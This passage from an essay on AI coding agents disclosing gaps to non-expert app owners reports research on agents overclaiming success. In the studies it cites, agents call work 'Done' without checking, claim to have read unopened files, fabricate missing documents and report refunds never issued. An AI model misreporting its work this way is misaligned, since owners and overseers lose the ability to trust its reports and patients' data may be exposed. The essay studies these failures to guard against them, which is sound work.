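The passage most relevant to gaps in a user's project is about consequences the user has overlooked, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, and to raise such considerations when appropriate. But a model that privately decides what somebody really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". For the booking app, this favours telling the owner about the exposed notes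 over silently deciding that the practice shouldn't have an app.

Under the 2025 version, a model that couldn't carry out part of a request was supposed to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. This covers a feature that the owner asked for and didn't get, but the most serious gaps in work done for non-experts tend to be things they never thought to request.

Users could not previously override the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz points out that in the new version this rule is a default, which a user can explicitly switch off. An owner who is tired of messages might do that without knowing what they will miss.

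OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. In March 2026 it measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests covered everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so the scores don't measure how often either model disclosed a gap. That same month OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to reduce unnecessary caveats. Reducing caveats is compatible with disclosing gaps as long as training removes only the caveats that fail the test above.

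### Warnings and enforced checks

A caveat works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. An enforced check instead tests the app automatically before release and blocks the release if the test fails. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) explain in *The VibeSec Reckoning* how their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks came to want such checks. A marketing colleague had used AI tools to build a prototype that assembles videos, and the team had to prepare it for use across 10,000 employees. The AI recommended making the file storage public. When the team objected, it replied that every company does this, and offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. On another occasion, the team noticed before running the code that it would have given an account used by the software access to databases far beyond its task.

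Both times, someone with the right knowledge asked the right question, which the physiotherapist couldn't have done. Koul and colleagues conclude that telling an AI to be secure isn't enough, because it can misunderstand or ignore the instruction, or give way when a user pushes back. They call asking an agent to write tests "a suggestion" and a build tool that rejects code with too few tests "a gate." They recommend automatic scans for insecure code, exposed passwords and unsafe settings, with the agent correcting its work until the scans pass. They also recommend templates in which file storage starts out private and a sound login is already in place. The templates may help non-experts most, because the owner never has to make those decisions.

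Their evidence is one company's account of one project, which went to 150 users during an internal hackathon. They had no comparable project that relied on warnings alone. The case for gates rests more on how they work. A gate raises *a* close to 1 for any fault it can detect, even if the owner doesn't understand the problem.

Xie's VibeGuard applies the idea at publication, to mistakes like the one that exposed Claude Code's source. Gaps that depend on the owner's situation, such as whether an access rule lets the right people in, are harder for a gate to catch. An agent told to continue until the scan passes may also pass it without removing the danger, as happened with the login errors in Deng and colleagues' audit. The model still has to check those gaps itself and disclose what it can't resolve. The physiotherapist won't install a gate, so the company that sells the app-building tool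 has to turn one on by default.

### A small trial before the launch

Some owners will doubt a caveat because they have seen the app work. A short trial can show them the problem. The model makes a copy of the app with two invented patients and asks the owner to log in as the first, then change the record number in the web address. If the second patient's notes appear, the owner will understand the problem without an explanation of access control. After the repair, the app should refuse the same request.

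The model can also demonstrate the other two gaps. It can add a short delay between when the app checks a slot and when it saves the booking, then ask the owner to book the same slot on two phones. For the backup, it can delete the copy's database and ask the owner to get the appointments back. The 2025 Spec recommended similar precautions for agents themselves, including a successful dry run before any action they can't reverse.

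The trial has to provoke these failures, because ordinary use may not reveal them. If one booking in a thousand collides with another, a trial with 50 bookings has only about a 5% chance of showing a collision (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Like the original demo, a quiet week with a few friendly testers would reassure the owner without provoking these failures. It is better for finding visible problems, such as a confusing page or an appointment type the owner forgot to request, and the testers can use invented notes.

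A demonstration takes more of the owner's time than a sentence does, so it makes most sense where the potential loss is large and the remedy needs the owner's money or consent, as with backups. If a demonstration takes ten minutes of the owner's time, worth £15, and raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.8 on a gap with £5,000 of expected harm, it averts another £1,500 of that harm. How much a demonstration adds is a guess until somebody compares it with a well-written caveat.

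### Blame, paternalism and hobby projects

One objection to disclosure is that it protects the company behind the AI more than it protects the user. If the model mentions the missing access check and the owner launches anyway, the company can use the warning as evidence that the owner knew. Lovable responded to the flaw in its customers' apps by saying that each customer is responsible for protecting their own data, which shows how easily a supplier can shift responsibility to its customers.

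The objection is right about caveats that stand in for a fix the model could have made, and about caveats that nobody could act on, such as a general notice that AI can make mistakes. But it doesn't justify silence. Under UK and EU data protection law, the practice is responsible for its patients' records whether or not anyone warned it, so leaving out the caveat removes the owner's chance to prevent the harm but not their responsibility for it. A fair test of a caveat is whether the owner can act on it, for example by keeping real patients off the app until the model has added the check.

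A different objection to blocking is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own projects, and software shouldn't stop them. OpenAI's position is close to this. The 2025 Spec compared the model to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. Mowshowitz reads the new version similarly, as telling the model to warn people about a bad choice and then let them make it.

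That is a good answer when the user bears the loss. Someone who has heard that their recipe collection has no backup, and doesn't care, should get the app without further argument. But the exposed notes belong to patients, who have accepted no risk and won't see the caveat, so respecting the owner's choices isn't enough to decide what happens to their records. The owner may not have made a choice at all. The hospital app's builder, for example, may not have known that it was public.

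Blocking a launch has drawbacks, because the model may be wrong and a practice may need its app by Monday. The model should therefore block a launch only when it has seen the gap, for instance by opening another patient's notes in a test. It should also block as little as possible, so that the owner can still change the app and show it to colleagues with invented data while the model works on the fix.

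People who build things for fun can object that a lecture on security spoils a weekend project. For most of these projects, the disclosure rule doesn't call for one. A puzzle game that stores nothing and runs on its maker's laptop has almost no *L*, so the model can hand it over without mentioning monitoring or access control.

But an app built as a hobby can still hold sensitive data. A running club's sign-up page may store home addresses and medical conditions. Even a game can leave its maker with a bill if the published code contains the key to a paid service, because a stranger can use that key. If there is a 5% chance of a £500 bill, the expected loss is £25, and a caveat that averts half of it is worth £12.50. The model can usually make the caveat unnecessary by moving the key out of the published code.

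## Reporting truthfully what was done and checked

After the model has fixed what it can and chosen what to disclose, it writes the work report. The physiotherapist will probably use those few paragraphs to decide whether to send patients the link, so the model needs evidence for every claim.

Before sending the report, the model can look in the transcript for an entry that supports each claim in its draft. If there is none, it should do the missing work or remove the claim. If a claim rests on a check, the model should also state what the check covered. For example, "All tests pass" could describe an app with only two tests, and the owner couldn't tell whether either one checked that patients can't open each other's notes.

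### Edited, tested and working

Editing code, testing it and confirming that it works for the user each need their own evidence. The table applies this to the booking app's access check.

| What the model writes | What the transcript must contain | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I edited the notes page to check whose record it is" | The saved change to the server code | The new code may not work |
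| "In a test, one patient could not open another's notes" | The request and the refusal, both after the last edit | The live app may still run the old code |
| "On the live app, patients can open only their own notes" | The same test at the public address, for every page that shows notes | A later change may undo the fix |

Agents often make the claim in one row when they only have evidence for a row above it. Wenhao Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft collected real examples in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026). In one, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every command that should have created a table, because each command began with a comment.

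Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report could have given the result of the test with the stand-in and added that startup in the real program still needed checking. The user would then have known what progress had been made and what to try next.

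A test result can also come from the wrong version of the software. One agent uploaded a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old code. For the booking app, the model should record which version it tested and confirm that patients are using that version.

Sometimes the agent misreads the check itself. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed the number of files and that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. If the agent had put that line next to its claim, a programmer could have spotted the mismatch, but the physiotherapist couldn't have. The model therefore has to read the full output before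 summarising it.

The owner also needs to learn what works, so a model shouldn't avoid these errors by claiming almost nothing. In another case, an agent said it had added explanatory pop-ups in seven places, but one was missing. Yang and colleagues recommend a correction that still reports the six pop-ups the agent added and names the place it missed.

### "Done" after 225 passing tests

In the clearest case in the collection, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and accept. A contributor had opened the pull request from their own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests (all passed), uploaded the result, and reported "Done."

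The user replied that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent looked up the name of the pull request's source and uploaded its work again under that name, but nothing changed. It eventually discovered that both uploads had gone to the main project, while the pull request took its changes from the contributor's copy. It uploaded the work to that copy, and this time it also checked that the pull request contained the new version and that the conflicts were gone.

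The agent had merged the changes, run the tests and uploaded the result before it wrote "Done." But the tests checked only the code, so they would have passed wherever the agent sent it. Looking at the pull request would have shown whether it included the changes. An accurate first report could have read: "I merged the changes and 225 tests pass. I uploaded the result to the main project. I have not checked that your pull request includes it." Having to write that last sentence might have prompted the agent to check.

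The same thing can happen with the booking app if the model repairs the access check in the project's files, tests it there and never updates the version that patients use. The developer in the earlier case could see from the pull request that something was wrong, but to the physiotherapist the app would look the same before and after the repair.

### How often real reports go wrong

To find out how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues took work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They compared the claims in 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that came before them. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 100 of those reports had two or more. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. They left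 claims unresolved when the evidence was unavailable, so some of those may also have been wrong.

In a separate set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted was wrong or corrected, agents overstated their success in 69.3%. The most common form, found in 110 claims, was calling something complete when a required part was missing. In 71 claims the agent promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result, such as the plugin test, as proof that the whole worked. The remaining categories were misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing, and faulty technical explanations. Since somebody had noticed all these errors, the 69.3% may not hold for unfaithful claims in general. A user who tries a broken feature will quickly find that it doesn't work, but may never question a wrong explanation.

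Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. Half of the cases took under six minutes, while the slowest tenth took more than 32. These times exclude time the agent spent waiting for the user, so they understate how long the user had to deal with the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The comparison didn't separate annoyance at the bug from annoyance at the report, so broken software may account for part of the difference.

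Yang and colleagues drew their challenged claims from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 20,574 sessions. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of those that remained. That growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample shifted towards command-line agents, where misreporting is more common, and the upward trend was not statistically significant within either type of tool.

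### Reviews that skip files

A coding agent may misreport its work because it misunderstood something technical, but saying it read a file it never opened is harder to excuse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a test called OverclaimBench. The test gave 12 models five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each task had between 100 and 519 files, few enough for every leading commercial model tested to hold in memory at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review, and nobody pressed them to lie.

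The researchers used the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Another AI model then compared each report with this record and sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions, where the agent disclosed that its review was partial; omissions, where it did not mention the gap; and overclaims, where it claimed to have read everything. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a payment service that stored full card numbers.

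| What happened | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, with an admission | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, with an omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, with an overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They wrote misleading reports on 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, with overclaims in 52.8% and omissions in 27.5%. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full.

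Runs with an overclaim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that covered every file. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the files, not because of the false claim. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The overclaim hides the unread files from the user, who then has no reason to ask for a second review. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where defects were hard to spot. A candid report can therefore come from a poor review, but it still tells the reader where to look next.

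Some reports omit important gaps even though every statement in them is true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6 Terra had never opened 85 of the modules. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of one of its proof reviews. It reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you." Likewise, if the model tested four of the booking app's nine pages that show patient data, it should name the five it didn't test.

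An agent should also choose a verb that shows how thoroughly it checked a file. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An agent that has only searched a file for one word should write "searched", because most people will take "reviewed" to mean that it read the whole file.

### Handing parts of the review to helpers

Many agents can pass parts of a job to subagents, copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this makes reports more accurate. They ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

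When the agents used subagents, they covered an average of 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But 93.8% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, up from 80.7%, and only 12 of the 195 disclosed that the review was incomplete.

When the agent had help from subagents, the share of misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5%, counting all 600 runs in each half. But if something was still missing, the main agent was less likely to mention it, possibly because it doesn't know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic's published document on the model's abilities and risks, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A main agent could ask each subagent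 for a list of the files it opened and compare these lists with the full set before writing the report.

The OverclaimBench rates don't apply to all AI work. The benchmark has only five tasks, which the researchers made large and intricate because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so its figures are based on 40 runs. Sorting the reports required judgement, but the AI judge was consistent. It assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test.

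### Failures that agents leave out

Smyth and colleagues gave agents jobs that they could finish, but in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't finish because something was broken, such as a file the agent had no way to open or a document that didn't exist. When the tool for reading files was disabled, the agents answered anyway without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks on average. When the document they had to download didn't exist, they invented one and saved it without indicating that it was made up in 45% of tasks.

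The wording of the request strongly affected how often the models reported failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A non-expert may impose a similar limit without meaning to, by asking "Is the app ready, yes or no?" The model can still answer briefly and add a sentence about any problem. Telling the three models not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still left 25–50% of failures unreported. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

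Pressure to deliver can also lead an AI agent to misreport its work. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, the instructions urged the agent to report progress and warned of a penalty for honestly reporting that the code was unchanged. The agent understood the defect in the code but overstated how much it had finished.

Agents can also fail when their tools work correctly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the database afterwards. In 616 of them, about 6%, the agent told the customer it had done something, such as issue a refund, but the database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success. It accounted for 45% to 48% of the agents' failures in the airline and retail tasks.

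In the telecom tasks, false success made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the service independently, as a real customer can see whether their phone has a signal. This may have kept the agents' claims accurate, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because only the telecom tasks worked this way, and they also differed from the other tasks in other respects.

### Checking the report before it goes out

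A second model can compare the draft report with the transcript before the owner sees it. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report, looks for the relevant records and judges each claim, giving a reason and the supporting evidence. It follows their list of error types, so it checks, for instance, whether a test result belongs to the version the agent delivered. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

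On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% on a measure called macro-F1, and the simple request scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 builds on two rates. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall (*R*) is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags. A checker could get perfect recall by flagging everything, or high precision by flagging only the most obvious case. F1 combines the two as

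F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*),

which is low if either rate is low. For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, for an F1 of 88.91%. The same calculation for faithful claims gave 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so the faithful claims don't dominate the score even though there are far more of them.

The difference in recall matters most to an owner. Out of every 100 unfaithful claims, the simple request missed about 40 and FaithDetector missed 13. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms were fairly harmless. For example, it flagged a claim that installing some software had created a certain file. The installation normally creates that file, but the agent had not looked for it afterwards. The scores could be somewhat too high, since the researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

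Advani got much worse results from AI judges. Five models read the customer-service conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any instructions, even when given the full task description. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple program that looked for telltale words and phrases scored 0.83.

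The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show exactly why one checker worked and the other didn't. A likely reason is that Advani's judges gave one verdict on the whole conversation, while FaithDetector compared each claim with a record. Fox and colleagues also found an advantage in having a model check doctors' notes fact by fact.

A checker of this kind can only test claims that are in the report, so it can't catch omissions. If the report never mentions backups, the checker has no claim about them to test. The model therefore also has to check the draft against its list of gaps to confirm that every gap it decided to disclose is there.

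### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies now test for some of this themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for falsely claiming that work is complete, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test in which Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This looks very encouraging, and Digital Applied (2026) highlights it in an article for engineering teams. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both results can be right because the tests set different tasks. A model that summarises code changes honestly may still exaggerate how much it read in a long and tedious review.

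Anthropic also examined how its staff's own sessions with Mythos 5 went wrong. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes that part of the card, reports that across 886 sessions the model repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. For the booking app, one such check would be to open the live address after an update, which takes seconds.

Progress from one model to the next has been uneven. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It was more likely to follow some system prompts, the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model, that asked it to assert things it knew to be false. This matters to non-experts because the company that sells an app-building tool writes those instructions, and the app's owner never sees them. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude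 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found its newest models communicated more clearly than earlier versions, but the owner still needs evidence that a clearly worded claim is true.

In September, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered more than false reports, so the result doesn't show that false reports also halved. OpenAI also says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which is another reason to check an agent's report against what it did and what its tools returned.

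### Owners who cannot challenge a report

Most of the evidence from real use comes from developers. The people in both SWE-chat and the larger collection that Tang and colleagues analysed had chosen to share their coding sessions, and many could read the code, run the tests or inspect a pull request. The researchers found most of the cases through these users' objections, so neither the 22.58% nor the 69.3% includes overclaims that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each of the 435 reports in their sample, whether or not the user had complained, but those reports were also written for developers. We still don't know how often agents mislead people like the physiotherapist.

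Agents seldom visibly corrected problems without being prompted. Tang and colleagues saw a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. They were unlikely to find many silent corrections, because they counted an episode only if the developer had objected. Still, the corrections they saw usually depended on somebody who knew enough to complain.

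A non-expert needs somebody else to do that work. The company behind the app-building tool can run a checker on every report and return unsupported claims to the agent, which then does the missing test or rewrites the sentence. For its most important claims, the agent can also include a test that the owner can do alone. To check that patients can open only their own notes, for example, the physiotherapist could repeat the trial with two invented patients on the live app. If the claim is false, the physiotherapist can report that without reading any code.

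## Wording caveats that a non-expert can act on

Suppose any patient who logs in to the booking app can read other patients' notes, and the model ends its work report with "The app may need additional security hardening." The caveat is true, but the physiotherapist may take it for a routine remark and send patients the link.

Experiments on caveats measure four outcomes. Trust is how reliable people think the AI is. Reliance is whether they go along with it, which researchers usually measure by how often people's final answers match the AI's. Checking is what people do to verify the AI's output themselves, such as opening a source. Accuracy is how often people end up right. A caveat can change one of these without changing the others. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and checking or rejecting it when it is wrong.

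Most of the experiments use factual questions with one right answer, so they are good evidence about caveats that call a claim uncertain but weaker evidence about caveats that report that something is missing, such as a backup.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A brief expression of doubt can change how people use an AI's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions in a preregistered experiment. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Kim and colleagues think accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

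Readers also respond to degrees of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with many different phrases. They relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". After the neutral "I would answer it's", they relied on it 68% of the time, as often as after "I'm fairly sure it's". People may therefore read an answer without a caveat as fairly confident.

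Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's own confidence with the confidence readers infer from its text. Their 301 participants read answers from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

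The researchers also tested versions of each explanation that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they selected the versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the AI's reliability better, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most readers didn't know the subject. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The physiotherapist is in a similar position, and a caveat that only expresses doubt about the app's security gives them no way to resolve that doubt.

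### Showing where the doubt lies

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps, with 192 people split evenly into four groups. Everyone got the same eight hard medical questions and the same AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

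| What people saw | Confidence in the AI (1–5) | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 3.58 | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 3.50 | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 3.44 | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 3.62 | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that the extra agreement was limited to its correct answers. The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened fewer links and searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a check in itself. Neither confidence in the AI nor accuracy differed significantly, so a study that measured only trust would have missed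 both changes in behaviour.

The scores came from an AI that is often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately left them uncorrected, so better calibrated scores might help more. The participants were well educated, and many in every group already expected AI to make mistakes. Some who checked still got the answer wrong because the questions were hard.

Marking a single doubtful item has worked better. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an AI to compare cars, and it gave a large SUV a very small cargo space. Few people questioned the figure when it was unmarked, but they were more likely to ask a follow-up question when it was coloured to show the AI's low confidence. The colour may have helped because it pointed to one figure that already looked odd and that people could look up.

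### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Models often support a claim with a paragraph of explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps people spot mistakes. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot had got them wrong. The AI's answer was wrong half the time and came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

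| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. Averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, participants were correct 44.5% of the time with a bare answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources.

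Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, though. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of that difference may reflect who chooses to click. People also took about a minute longer on questions where they clicked. A caveat therefore can't depend on the physiotherapist following a link to learn what the problem is.

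People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. One contradictory explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. The result is still a reason for a model to report conflicting evidence. If the access check passed on a test copy and failed on the live app, the work report should give both results.

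### Disclaimers and habituation

Many AI products carry a fixed disclaimer, such as a line saying AI can make mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data with 508 people, who judged the chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more. The researchers measured opinions, so the disclaimer might still have changed what people did.

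Such lines fail partly because of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. According to the warning research summarised in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a person has to notice a warning, then understand it, then act on it. Someone who has seen the same line under hundreds of answers stops noticing it, so better wording can't help them.

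Ignoring a fixed disclaimer is also partly reasonable. The same line appears whether or not an app exposes patients' notes, so the owner can't use it to find out whether theirs does. But the owner may also skip a specific caveat because it looks like the disclaimer. A model can reduce this risk by writing a caveat only when it has a particular gap to report, and by keeping it away from any standard closing lines.

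Todkar's own experiment adds little to the case. Fifty-two people rated short passages on finance, medicine and AI, and said how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Its position made no significant difference. Passages with no disclaimer still averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated position, so the question evidently didn't measure influence well. Each person saw about ten passages in one sitting, so the experiment can't show the effect of months of repetition. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more.

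AI companies have been dropping their medical disclaimers, O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, thinks this makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. Dropping a disclaimer that nobody reads may do little harm, but a company that wants people to use its product more also has a reason to drop caveats about real gaps in the model's work.

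### What people ask for and how they respond

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people, of whom 250 were ordinary users of generative AI and the rest built AI products or worked on AI policy. Only 28% of the ordinary users thought that transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders. Labels showing how confident the AI is were among the things users missed most. Users' average rating of the labels' importance, on a 100-point scale, was 55 points higher than the percentage of users who said they had them.

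Users also wanted different things as the stakes rose. Smith and colleagues asked them to pick the three most useful features for a given situation. For a low-stakes question, 12% chose a statement of what the AI should and shouldn't be used for, compared with 44% for a health question. But people may not benefit from the features they prefer. The single confidence score in the medical experiment, for example, didn't make anyone's answers more accurate.

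*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI response and the user's next message from real conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on without visible doubt in the rest. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 1.10 times as high as after other answers. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.04 times as high.

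In conversations about technical help, which are most similar to the physiotherapist's, uncertain claims received slightly more requests for support and fewer objections. A typical request is "Are you sure?", addressed to the AI that made the claim. A model that writes a caveat should therefore be ready to answer with a test result.

The data can't show that the uncertain wording caused these replies, and the data leave out users who opened a link or asked a colleague. While 31.9% of the responses invoked research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a web address, so users often had no link to open.

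An AI can also make people less careful by asking good questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Two of each person's three plans broke a stated requirement. The AI first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. They spent 55 seconds on average reading each plan, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39%. Their general trust in the AI was no higher. They were also more likely to accept a faulty plan when the mistake was in a part the AI had asked about.

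Asking the landlord which country the flat is in may lead them to assume that every clause is valid there. If the model hasn't confirmed that, it can refer to the answer in its caveat: "You told me the flat is in Portugal. I have not confirmed that the deposit clause is valid there."

### A caveat in four parts

After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues pointed out each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the specific problem, 90% where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. A vague suspicion therefore made almost no difference. These figures rely on participants' recollections, and people who spot mistakes may differ in other ways. But a caveat like "may need additional security hardening" can give the physiotherapist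 little more than a vague suspicion.

A more useful caveat tells the owner what is missing, what could happen, when it matters and who can fix it. Suppose the model has written the missing access check but can't switch it on, because the database belongs to an account it has no access to. Its caveat could read:

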